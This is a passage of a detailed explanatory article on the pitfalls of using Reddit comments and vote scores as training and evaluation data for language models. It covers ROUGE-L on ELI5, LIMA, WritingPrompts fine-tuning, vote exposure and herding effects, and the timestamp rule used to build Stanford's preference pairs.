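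The ranking grades answers with ROUGE-L, which compares a generated answer $g$ with a reference answer $r$ by word overlap. In its usual form,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(g, r)}{|g| + |r|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $|g|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths in words. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

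If the reference is "jellyfish have a net of nerves instead of a brain", the false answer "jellyfish have a brain instead of a net of nerves" shares six words with it in the same order and scores 60. The correct answer "they lack a brain but carry a loose ring of neurons" shares only two and scores 19.

Real answers are longer and the differences are smaller, but the metric still fails. Krishna and colleagues scored several kinds of answer on the validation set:

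| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A Reddit answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, a published system that retrieves documents | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The longest Reddit answer to the same question | 21.2 |

Copying the question five times scores higher on ROUGE-L than both published systems. The team's system also scores higher than the human answer, but volunteers who compared the two chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties, so the ROUGE-L ranking was wrong. An open question has many good answers with few words in common, and longer outputs tend to score higher whatever they contain. A gain of two or three points on ELI5 could come from longer answers alone.

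The second flaw is that many of the held-out questions weren't new. For each of 300 validation questions, the team retrieved the seven most similar training questions and asked crowdworkers whether any of them was a paraphrase. At least one was for 81% of the 300. TF-IDF had missed these repeats because it relies on shared words, and people word the same question differently. The exact share is uncertain, since the workers agreed only moderately well and an automatic classifier found repeats for just 43.6% of the validation set. The researchers say the classifier missed many real paraphrases, but even its figure is high for a test of unfamiliar questions.

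Overlap lets a system score well by reusing training answers. On the test set, copying the longest answer to any of the seven nearest training questions scored 18.5, compared with 17.4 for BART + DPR and 14.1 for RAG. It is hard to say how much overlap inflated the scores of systems that write their own answers. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.6 on questions for which the classifier had found a repeat and 24.2 on the others, but ROUGE-L would barely register a real difference in quality. Retrieval scores differed more, with the system's first choice of document right for 17.0% of the repeated questions and 10.4% of the rest.

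The documents hardly affected the answers. When the team replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L went from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages by 40% to 33%, a gap that chance could easily produce with fewer than 200 ratings. When a setting made the model's word choice more varied, the volunteers leaned towards the answers written with random passages. In 2019, one of the models that Fan and colleagues trained had already scored 28.3 on ROUGE-1, a version of the metric that counts single shared words, both with and without the support document.

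A likely cause is how the dataset was built. People answered the questions on Reddit without seeing these documents, which researchers matched to the questions afterwards. Much of a typical answer is therefore missing from its document, and a model trained to reproduce the answer learns to write things the document doesn't support. This distorts KILT's combined score, which counts an answer's ROUGE-L only if the system also retrieved the right page. The score doesn't measure whether the answer used the page, so a team could rank highly by combining a good search engine with a language model that doesn't use the page.

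Krishna and colleagues found that their human judges also struggled. Most were graduate students in computer science, and they had to judge answers about history, politics and biology. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and had the most trouble when an answer was partly right but then contradicted or repeated itself.

If such judges make random mistakes, a reported preference moves towards 50%. Let $w$ be the true share of pairs in which system A is better, and $p$ the chance that a judge picks the better answer. The judges will then prefer A with frequency

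$$wp + (1-w)(1-p).$$

If system A is better 90% of the time and judges are right 75% of the time, the judges will prefer A 70% of the time. Random mistakes can make a large improvement look modest. If judges reward fluent writing because they can't check the facts, the less accurate system can even win.

### A small set chosen by hand

Developers who distrust votes can read the comments and pick the good ones themselves. The best-known case is LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They believed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style, so a small set of good examples should be enough.

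LIMA selected Stack Exchange examples by rule but chose Reddit examples by hand from the most upvoted posts in two subreddits. According to the paper, Reddit users tend to reward entertainment more than help, and a sarcastic comment often gets more votes than an informative one. The training data included 150 prompts from r/WritingPrompts with good responses, among them love poems and short science fiction. Another 70 questions from r/AskReddit, all of which made sense from the title alone, served only as test prompts. LIMA left out their answers because the top ones weren't reliable enough.

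Reddit thus supplied 15% of LIMA's training examples, all of them creative writing. This fits the team's complaint, since stories are meant to entertain, but entertainment can distract from an explanation. The complaint is an impression, however, as Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often a joke beats a serious answer.

Human judges found LIMA's replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, with both models as they stood in April 2023. That was a striking result for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, but it doesn't show what effect the Reddit stories had. The experiments on quality and diversity used Stack Exchange and wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, rather than Reddit.

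### Training on 25,000 high-scoring stories

Researchers still use WritingPrompts, now with votes as a filter. In *Right in the Right Way* (July 2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues ranked the stories in a curated version of the dataset by comment score and kept 25,000 high-scoring ones. They used these to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024, and measured how often the language model GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred its stories to human ones.

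Plain supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's win rate and moved its stories further from human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing. The stories resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of imitation. During training the model always continues human text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake puts it in a situation that was absent from its training and leads to more mistakes.

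They then tried reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned model. A story earned a reward if a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. This raised the win rate more than any other method, but the stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault that was almost absent with the other methods. The team measured such shifts with the total variation distance,

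$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of model stories and human stories in category $k$ of a feature. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The excess of ominous stories alone puts the distance for tone at 0.4 or more.

Their own method, VARL, also trains a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote a given story. The reward becomes

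$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the judge prefers the model's story,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model writes too many ominous stories, the discriminator learns that ominous stories are probably model-written, and the reward for them falls. The discriminator receives a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. When given the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and training became unstable.

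VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below reinforcement learning alone, but its stories were more varied and closer to the human ones. A 50% win rate would mean parity, so the judge still preferred the human stories most of the time. Those stories were hard to beat because Reddit readers had already voted for them, and larger models might well do better.

The same 25,000 stories hurt the model when supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy them word by word, but helped when it was trained to write text that a discriminator would mistake for them. A poor result from supervised fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that votes picked bad stories. The reported comparisons don't include a model trained on low-scoring or randomly chosen stories, so the benefit of selecting by votes is unmeasured here too.

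### Simple questions and simple answers

A model trained on a subreddit's posts may pick up their house style as well as their content. r/explainlikeimfive, for example, asks for simple explanations, which help a child more than a physicist. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of this style in GPT-4. They had it explain 400 "why" questions at three levels (elementary school, high school and graduate school) and asked people to guess the intended level of each explanation. People guessed correctly about 50% of the time. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected explanations from the web, taking the elementary ones from r/explainlikeimfive, and people guessed the level of these web explanations correctly 79% of the time.

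Some of GPT-4's explanations for high-school or graduate readers came across as elementary. The questions that prompted them resembled r/explainlikeimfive questions more than the other questions did (p < 0.05). Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 produces a simpler explanation when a question resembles those usually paired with simple answers in its training data.

This is plausible, but it's only a correlation. The questions people like to ask on r/explainlikeimfive may also be ones that are hard to answer at a graduate level. The study doesn't show what GPT-4 learned from Reddit, and the version it tested dates from 2023. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the subreddit's answers and one without, and compare how well each adapts to an expert reader. Until then, someone who fine-tunes on ELI5 should at least mix in answers written for other audiences.

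### Rewriting threads into questions

Another option is to keep the information in a thread but discard the way people wrote it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for its openly released language model. The team selected subreddits on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite post-comment pairs as multiple-choice questions with answers, using seven formats for variety. They called the result Reddit-to-Flashcards.

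The full Reddit-to-Flashcards set has 21.6 billion tokens. The team used 5.9 billion of them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on about 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Their 5.9% share of that text is smaller than Reddit's 15% share in LIMA, but it amounts to far more text. This part of the data does not include the original comments.

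To measure the effect, the team took a partly trained model and continued training it on 5 billion tokens of flashcards mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with a copy that got 10 billion tokens of web text alone:

| Benchmark | Web text only | With flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (multiple choice, science) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
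| GenQA (questions with written answers) | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

The flashcards improved results on multiple-choice questions but slightly lowered most others, including results on questions that require a written answer. One exception was a second programming benchmark, which rose from 9.6 to 11.2. The pattern suggests that much of the gain came from practice with the format. In similar tests, the Reddit flashcards raised multiple-choice results outside science and mathematics by a little over 2 points, while another project's question-and-answer pairs, generated from ordinary web pages, raised them by 1.9.

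Rewriting removes the jokes, greetings and edit notes that make raw comments awkward to imitate. It doesn't in itself correct factual errors, though GPT-4o-mini may fix some using information from its training, and may add others. Measuring what Reddit contributes would require giving the same model the same instructions with a different source, such as textbook pages on the same subjects.

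## What a comment's score measures

Labeling a preference pair by score assumes that the higher-scoring reply is the better one. This assumption can be wrong even if every vote is honest, because a comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it.

Let a comment's exposure $E$ be the number of readers who saw it and could have voted on it, and let its net approval $a$ be its upvotes minus its downvotes, divided by $E$. By Stanford's definition, the score is then

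$$S = 1 + E \times a.$$

The datasets record a comment's score $S$ but not its exposure $E$. If one comment outscored another, a builder can't tell whether readers liked it more or whether more readers saw it.

In a hypothetical thread, one question gets four replies. Reply A is posted first. Reply C is posted late, but the thread then reaches Reddit's front page, which brings in many readers.

| Comment | Posted | Readers | Net approval | Score |
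|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hour 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 101 |
| B | hour 6 | 500 | 30% | 151 |
| C | hour 8 | 1,500 | 8% | 121 |
| D | hour 9 | 100 | 20% | 21 |

The four replies rank B, D, A, C by approval but B, C, A, D by score. Comparing scores therefore mislabels three of the six pairs, putting C above A and both C and A above D.

A big gap in scores is no guarantee of a correct label. Without the automatic point, the ratio of two scores is the ratio of exposures times the ratio of approvals:

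$$\frac{S_C - 1}{S_D - 1} = \frac{E_C}{E_D} \times \frac{a_C}{a_D} = 15 \times 0.4 = 6.$$

C's score is almost six times D's, although its net approval is less than half as high. Posting times, which Stanford uses, give a builder only a rough indication of exposure.

Net approval also depends on both readers' opinions and how likely they are to vote. If a share $v$ of readers vote and a share $u$ of their votes are upvotes, then net approval is $a = v(2u - 1)$. A reply that 30% of readers upvote and nobody downvotes has the same net approval as one that 40% upvote and 10% downvote. A reply that prompts readers to vote can have higher net approval than one that more readers found useful but didn't vote on.

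Real participation is probably far lower than in the invented thread. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. With so few votes, chance matters even when exposure is equal. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two comments, 1.5% of them upvote the better one, 1% upvote the other, and nobody downvotes. The expected counts are 15 and 10, but the worse comment gets more upvotes about 14% of the time.

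### Early votes bring later readers

Exposure builds up over time, and on Reddit it depends on earlier votes. If $E_t$ is the number of new readers in hour $t$ and $a_t$ is the net approval among them, the score is

$$S = 1 + \sum_t E_t\, a_t.$$

$E_t$ depends on the votes cast before hour $t$ because Reddit uses votes to rank comments. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes the default order, "best", as putting comments with the highest ratio of upvotes to downvotes first. The ratio alone would rank a comment with two upvotes and no downvotes above one with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes, so the actual formula presumably also accounts for the number of votes.

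Reddit ranks a comment only against the other replies to the same post or comment. It displays the top 200 comments by default, but a popular post can attract thousands, which leaves many comments with few readers. Each of Stanford's pairs consists of two top-level comments on the same post, so they competed for the same places on the page, and an early vote for one could reduce the number of people who read the other.

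The thread as a whole competes for readers too. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the "hot" score by which Reddit ranked posts within a subreddit in 2014:

$$\log(\text{upvotes} - \text{downvotes}) - \frac{\text{age in minutes}}{750}.$$

If the logarithm is base ten, a post needs ten times the net votes to offset being 12.5 hours older. A thread can climb this ranking because people like the question, and whichever comments are then at the top gain readers regardless of their quality.

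The effect of position is clearest for posts, because experimenters can show the same post in different places. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three that they wanted to read. Different participants saw the same posts in rotated order. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%, which would lower a 20% chance to about 13%. Participants rarely said that position had influenced them. Rank made no significant difference to how they rated the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

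The effect can be much larger over a post's lifetime. Stoddard studied articles on Hacker News, a site for programmers with a design similar to Reddit's, that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. Whether they started on the first or second page depended largely on what else was in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

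### When readers can see the score

Herding, the effect of a visible score on later readers' votes, changes $a_t$ rather than $E_t$. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested for it in 2013 by adding random votes to comments on another, smaller social news site. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, a single added upvote significantly raised a comment's final total, while a single added downvote had little effect. The site ordered comments by time, so the extra vote couldn't move a comment up the page, and the rise most likely came from people reacting to the score itself. Stanford cites this experiment in its dataset's documentation and adds that it is unclear whether herding changes a reader's preference permanently or only temporarily.

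Glenski and Weninger ran the experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, after a delay of up to an hour, randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. A second program did the same with the newest comment on a post that was gaining popularity. Four days later the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

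| | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score of posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Average final score of comments | no significant change | −37.4% |

Posts with the added upvote were also 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever the program did, so the averages reflect a minority of posts that scored much higher.

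These percentages combine the effects of herding and ranking, because a vote on Reddit changes both the score that readers see and the position of the post or comment. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. They suspect that a single early downvote pushed some comments in large threads out of the 200 displayed, which would explain the size of the loss.

The result for comments is more relevant to preference pairs than the result for posts, but it is less certain. The paper's methods section gives the number of comments as 96,486, while its introduction gives 128,316. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of receiving an upvote, a downvote or no vote, which should have produced three groups of about 32,200, give or take a few hundred. The groups actually had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such a split, so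 either the assignment was uneven or comments dropped out of some groups more than others. If dropping out was related to the score, the 37.4% figure could be quite inaccurate. The groups of posts show no such imbalance.

Other experiments suggest that a visible count affects what people notice more than how they judge it. In MusicLab, a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, website visitors could listen to unknown songs and download them. The researchers split visitors into separate "worlds", most of which ranked songs by downloads within that world. A song could be a hit in one world and go nearly unnoticed in another, though the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded. According to Stoddard, a later analysis by Krumme and colleagues found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it.

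Chan and colleagues also hid the vote and comment counts from some participants, which made no significant difference to what people picked or how they rated it. But every post in their screenshots had already reached the popular feed, so participants may not have learned much from the counts. The contrast is starker when a new comment with a score of −1 appears next to one with a score of 40.

### How well scores track approval

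Position and early luck affect scores so much that scores might be nearly useless as a measure of approval. Stoddard tested this for posts by estimating the score each would have received if the same number of people had seen every post, without any sign of its popularity. This estimate measures net approval at equal exposure, which is what a preference pair should compare.

Stoddard recorded the votes and position of posts in several large subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. A post that slips from 10th place to 40th shows how quickly votes fall with position, and two posts that have held the same place show which one attracts votes faster. The model for the votes that post $i$ receives in one interval while in position $j$ is

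$$\text{votes} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\exp(p_j + q_i + \beta_1 \cdot \text{age} + \beta_2 \log S)\big),$$

where $p_j$ captures how many people look at that position, $q_i$ captures how readily they vote on that post, and the last two terms allow for aging and for the visible score. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so exposure and response multiply as they do in the formula for the score. Stoddard then multiplied each post's estimated voting rate by the difference between its shares of upvotes and downvotes. To check the method, Stoddard applied it to the MusicLab worlds with popularity rankings. It predicted downloads in a world with random order and no counts accurately, apart from a constant factor.

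The rank correlation between estimated quality and actual score was 0.75 in r/todayilearned, 0.63 in r/videos and r/pics, 0.59 in r/news and 0.54 in r/worldnews. If the two quantities roughly follow a joint normal distribution, labeling the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen posts as the better one would be wrong about 31% of the time at a correlation of 0.54 and about 22% of the time at 0.75.

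Scores performed this well partly because better posts also got more views. The correlation between estimated quality and views ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 across the five subreddits. Ranking by votes gives a few posts an undeserved advantage, but it also moves good posts up, and the extra views then exaggerate a real difference in quality instead of reversing it.

These correlations probably overstate how closely score tracks quality. Stoddard calculated a post's score and its estimated quality from the same votes, so a lucky run of upvotes would raise both. The analysis also left out posts that disappeared before they had collected enough votes, and the median post in the Reddit data had 38 votes. Some of the missing posts were good. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of academic research on the site, cites a finding by Gilbert that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links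 the first time someone submitted them.

Links can get a second chance because other users repost them. Of the videos that did well on r/videos in 2012 and had over a million views on YouTube, only 59% succeeded on their first submission. A comment that nobody noticed rarely gets another chance because the discussion has moved on, so scores may well be less reliable for comments than for posts, though Stoddard didn't study comments. Researchers can't apply the same correction to Stanford's dataset because the method needs repeated snapshots of votes and positions, and the dataset has only one final score for each comment.

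### Whose votes count

A score differs from the average reader's opinion because of exposure, and also because some readers vote much more than others. Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what, but it has let users make their own voting history public. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used these public records to build a system that predicts how chosen members of a community would vote. The sample has 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in 18 subreddits about politics, science, jokes, identity and teenage life.

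Upvotes made up 74% of these votes, and the most active 10% of users cast 86% of all the votes. On average, they voted about 55 times as often as the other users. If heavy voters share a taste that other readers don't, the score will mostly reflect that taste.

People who publish their votes may differ from other voters. They had to find a setting that Reddit's newer design makes less prominent, which suggests they are long-standing or unusually engaged users. Someone who votes on embarrassing or politically risky posts has a reason to leave the setting off, and someone who turns it on may vote more carefully afterwards. The published votes were also on posts, and people may vote differently on comments. Voting is likely to be concentrated among heavy voters outside this group too, since a small minority contributes most of the activity in many online communities, but the exact shares may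 differ.

He et al. found that a post's score predicted an individual's vote with 65.9% accuracy, compared with 81.96% for their model, which also used the individual's voting history. The first figure isn't a general rate at which the crowd matches an individual, because guessing "upvote" every time would be right for 74% of a random sample of these votes. But the gap between the two methods suggests that people differ in stable ways that a single total hides. When the team used the model to select r/teenagers posts for members also active in r/Feminism and for members also active in r/MensRights, the two feeds were clearly different. A post's score in r/teenagers combines both groups' votes, in whatever proportion they happened to vote. The score also reflects the votes of Reddit's users, who Stanford notes are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries.

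Voters may not have read what they vote on. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people voted on posts without reading the content 73% of the time. The problem should be smaller for comments, which appear in full on the page, but a voter can still react to only the first line of a long reply.

### What voters reward

Two studies measured which kinds of writing get high scores. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) started from 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compared posts in the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with posts from the bottom half on the same day. It also accounted for the author's earlier scores, activity and account age, since a well-known author may get votes for any text.

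Readability had one of the largest effects, with 40% higher odds of a high score for each standard deviation increase. In a sample where one post in four scores high, this would raise the chance from 25% to about 32%. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" had a much smaller effect, reducing the odds by 3%, which would lower the same chance to about 24%. Words of assent such as "agree" or "OK" raised the odds by 2%, but counting such words doesn't measure whether a post shared the community's opinions, which might matter far more.

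The same study found that posts inviting a broad discussion did much better than narrow requests for help, and that posts made up mostly of questions did worse. This affects a dataset's prompts as well as its replies. Stanford's dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10, so its questions probably lean toward those that many people enjoy discussing and away from one person's specific problem.

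*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audits Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature. The researchers asked it 10,000 questions three times each and collected all the threads it drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments. They ranked the comments in each thread by score and tested how rank related to ten features of the language. Formal comments tended to score higher than others in the same thread, while comments that described personal experience or expressed positive emotion tended to score lower. Toxic comments and those with negative emotion scored slightly higher, with coefficients of 0.011 and 0.016 respectively on a scale where the ranks in each thread run from 0 to 1.

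Some of these differences may come from how many people saw a comment rather than what voters liked. Comparing comments within a thread removes differences between threads, but a comment still gains from being early and near the top. A short "thank you so much" deep in a conversation is warm and informal, but few people see it, so its score will be low even if they all approve. Many such replies would make voters appear to dislike warmth. Restricting the comparison to top-level comments would remove much of this problem. When the team did this in its analysis of which comments Reddit Answers selects, the apparent penalty for positive emotion almost disappeared.

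The two studies disagree about toxicity, which one found lowered the odds of a high score by about 5% for posts in 2020. The disagreement may arise because the studies covered different communities and years and used different controls. People may also tolerate a cutting reply more than a hostile post. Both effects are too small to support a general claim about whether Reddit users reward rudeness.

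Neither study measured humor. The claim that jokes beat helpful answers is based largely on impressions such as the one in LIMA. It is plausible for r/AskReddit, but moderators in stricter subreddits may remove jokes before many people can vote on them.

A reward model trained on scores can pick up any of these tendencies. Rewarding readability does little harm, because readability is usually a virtue. The lower scores for personal experience are more worrying, because someone who asks what recovering from an operation is like may want a personal account.

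### Comments and votes since 2023

Stanford's dataset includes only posts made before 2023, so almost all of its comments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Someone who collects Reddit pairs now can't assume that a person wrote each comment, and can't tell from its text or score whether one did.

A pair that includes a machine-written comment can still be useful, because the votes may come from people. But a program can reply within seconds of a post, which gives its comment the early exposure that A had in the invented thread. The comment's style may also raise its score. In the Reddit Answers audit, Goyal and colleagues compared comments by Reddit users with answers to the same questions by two OpenAI models. First-person singular words made up 3.3% of the users' text, but only 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's and 0.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o-mini also wrote more formally than the users, and more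 formal comments tend to score higher, while GPT-5 wrote less formally. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward the habits of whichever chatbot was popular at the time. Filtering these comments out by style is unreliable, because style varies between models and anyone can instruct a model to write like a Reddit user.

Machine-written text is a more direct problem when comments are used as demonstrations. A model fine-tuned on top-scoring comments is supposed to learn from people, but if chatbots wrote some of those comments, the model will partly imitate other models, including their errors.

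Coordinated voting distorts the labels. Suppose a comment would have had 200 readers and a net approval of 5%, for a score of 11. Ten fake upvotes make it 21. If they arrive early and the better position triples the comment's readership, the score becomes $1 + 600 \times 0.05 + 10 = 41$. Real readers then account for 20 of the 30 added points, so removing the fake accounts afterwards would not undo most of the increase. Automated voting was once easy. In 2013 and 2014, Glenski and Weninger's programs cast about 129,000 random votes, and periodic checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked the programs or ignored their votes. Reddit's defenses have presumably changed since then.

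One of those defenses also adds noise to the scores. To confuse spammers, Reddit used to alter the upvote and downvote totals it displayed while keeping the difference between them accurate. In July 2014 it replaced the totals with a points system that is only approximately accurate, although its administrators said that the rankings remained correct. A label that depends on a difference of one or two points may therefore not even match the actual votes.

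Reddit Answers, which launched in December 2024, may also change how many people see a comment. Within a thread, it strongly favors comments that already have high scores. The comments it selected had a median score percentile of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the rest. Because it links to the comments it quotes, it could send more readers to high-scoring comments long after the original discussion ended.

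Anyone building a new dataset should at least store the date of each comment and the date they collected its score. They can then train a reward model on older pairs and test whether it predicts newer pairs from the same subreddit less accurately. A drop in accuracy would be a reason to inspect the newer comments, though a change in the subreddit's readers or topics could also cause one.

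## Turning scores into preference pairs

Someone who has only final scores can't undo the effects of exposure, but can choose which pairs to trust. The main methods discard pairs whose scores probably reflect exposure or chance, and treat the rest as judgments of quality. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) took this approach first, and LitBench later followed it with stricter rules.

### From subreddits to 385,563 pairs

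Stanford began by choosing 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where posts usually asked a question or gave an instruction. Readers also had to value replies for being helpful, and the replies had to rest on more than personal experience. r/askscience met this last condition, but r/AskAmericans did not.

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit. The team took the 1,000 posts with the highest all-time scores and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each. This produced up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. A subreddit's most popular posts are also the most likely to have drawn many outside readers at once, which matters for the timing rule below.

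The team kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 without adult material. They dropped posts and comments by moderators and deleted users, as well as comments by the post's author. Early comments on an edited question may answer a version that no longer exists. Moderators often post notices about the rules, and the person who asked the question often posts thanks or clarifications, rather than answers. The listed rules don't exclude edited comments, so some comments may differ from the text that people voted on.

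The dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2, so every comment received more upvotes than downvotes. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns to tell a liked reply from a better-liked one, but it gets no examples of replies with more downvotes than upvotes.

A few posts attract far more comments than the rest, so the team collected at most 50 comments per post. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, although far fewer pass the other rules. The team edited the text only lightly, expanding abbreviations such as "CMV" ("change my view") and replacing most links with their visible text.

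Finally, the team divided the posts into 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. They split by post, so no comment appears in both training and test data. But the search step collects similar posts on purpose, so two versions of the same question can still end up in different splits, as happened with ELI5.

The number of pairs per subreddit ranges from 3,041 for r/AskSocialScience to 62,888 for r/AskEngineers. The engineering, cooking and baking forums and r/changemyview together supply just over half of the pairs, so an accuracy figure for the whole dataset mostly reflects those four.

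### The timestamp rule

The Stanford team keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. The earlier comment has had more time to collect readers, so if the later one still outscores it, readers probably preferred the later one. The team discards pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score, because its extra time could explain the difference.

The dataset's documentation contradicts itself on this point. Stanford describes the rule as above in the introduction, but in the numbered list of criteria, the preferred comment is the one written "no later than" the other. The `seconds_difference` field shows that the introduction is correct, because it records how long after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the numbered list would keep the pairs that the rule is meant to remove.

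In the raspberry thread, for example, the enzyme comment has a score of 340 and the stain comment 166 in the copy of this record in *SHP-2*, a larger successor to the dataset. The enzyme comment was posted two seconds after the stain comment, so neither had a meaningful head start. The stain comment's score is high for a reply that doesn't answer the question.

The rule assumes that the earlier comment had at least as many readers as the later one. If so, a later comment with a higher score must also have had higher net approval. Nobody can check this assumption for a given pair without data on how many people saw each comment.

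In the invented thread with four replies, A appeared at hour 0 and reached a score of 101, B at hour 6 with 151, C at hour 8 with 121, and D at hour 9 with 21. Their order by net approval was B, D, A, C. Different rules keep different pairs:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Correct by net approval |
|---|---|---|
| The higher score wins | All six | 3 of 6 |
| The higher score wins if it is at least twice the lower | A, B and C, each over D | 1 of 3 |
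| The higher score wins if it belongs to the later comment | B over A, C over A | 1 of 2 |
| The same, with a gap of at least 25% | B over A | 1 of 1 |
| The same, with at least twice the score | None | – |

The pair that ranks C over A is wrong because the late rush of readers to C breaks the assumption. Without the automatic point, C's score was 1.2 times A's, but C had 1.5 times as many readers.

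LitBench uses a 25% margin, measured as a share of the higher score. C leads A by 20 points out of 121, or 17%, so that pair is dropped, while B leads A by 50 out of 151, or 33%, so that pair is kept. A gap of at least 25% means the higher score is at least 1.33 times the lower, so the label stays correct even if the later comment had up to about a third more readers. Requiring twice the score would allow for about twice the readers, but no pair in this thread would qualify.

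Without the timestamp rule, requiring twice the score gives worse results here than comparing scores alone, because all three pairs it keeps include D, which few people saw.

The timestamp rule also removes good pairs. B was better than both C and D and outscored them, but the rule drops both pairs because B was posted first. The first comment in a thread can never be the preferred reply, and the last can never be the rejected one. Any feature of the text that correlates with posting time will therefore help predict the label, even if voters don't care about it. For instance, long replies take longer to write, so the rule may favor length even if readers don't.

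A late comment can also rise on a few chance upvotes and then gain more readers than the older ones below it. Such comments are more likely than others to overtake an earlier one, so the rule selects some of the cases in which its assumption is false. The rule still removes many pairs that a head start could explain, and in ordinary threads this benefit probably outweighs the problem.

### Comparing comments posted within an hour

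The earlier paper *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes DialogRPT, a group of models built at Microsoft to pick the most engaging reply in a conversation. To control for time, the researchers paired two replies to the same post or comment only if they were posted within an hour of each other and the gap in their feedback passed a threshold. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could appear only as the loser of a pair.

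This method lets an early comment win, so it avoids the built-in link between posting late and being preferred. It also keeps unpopular replies as negative examples, which SHP leaves out. Its weakness is that in a busy thread, comments posted within an hour of each other can still have very different numbers of readers. In the invented thread, only C and D are within an hour of each other, and C is labeled as preferred because it has the higher score. This label is wrong because C had 15 times as many readers.

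Someone using SHP can combine the two ideas by using `seconds_difference` to drop pairs with long gaps, but it isn't obvious that this would help. Two comments posted minutes apart probably had more similar exposure, but a comment that outscores one posted six hours earlier has usually overcome a larger disadvantage. A builder could train on short-gap and long-gap pairs separately and check which labels a group of readers agrees with more often.

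DialogRPT's training data contains 133 million pairs from 2011 and 2012, but votes supply the labels for only about 41 million. Other pairs use the number of direct replies or the length of the conversation that followed, and some pair a human reply with a random or machine-written one. The model picked the higher-scoring reply in 68.3% of vote-based pairs from 2013, compared with 53.1% for a simple method based on length and 57.1% for one based on the average success of each word.

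Votes and conversation length favor different replies. For the comment "I love NLP!", Gao and colleagues' model trained on votes gives its highest prediction, 0.61, to a reply offering a free textbook. It gives 0.35 to "Can you tell me how it works?", while their model trained on conversation length gives that question 0.70. Votes are probably the better choice for training a model to give helpful answers, because a reply can start a long discussion by being unclear or wrong.

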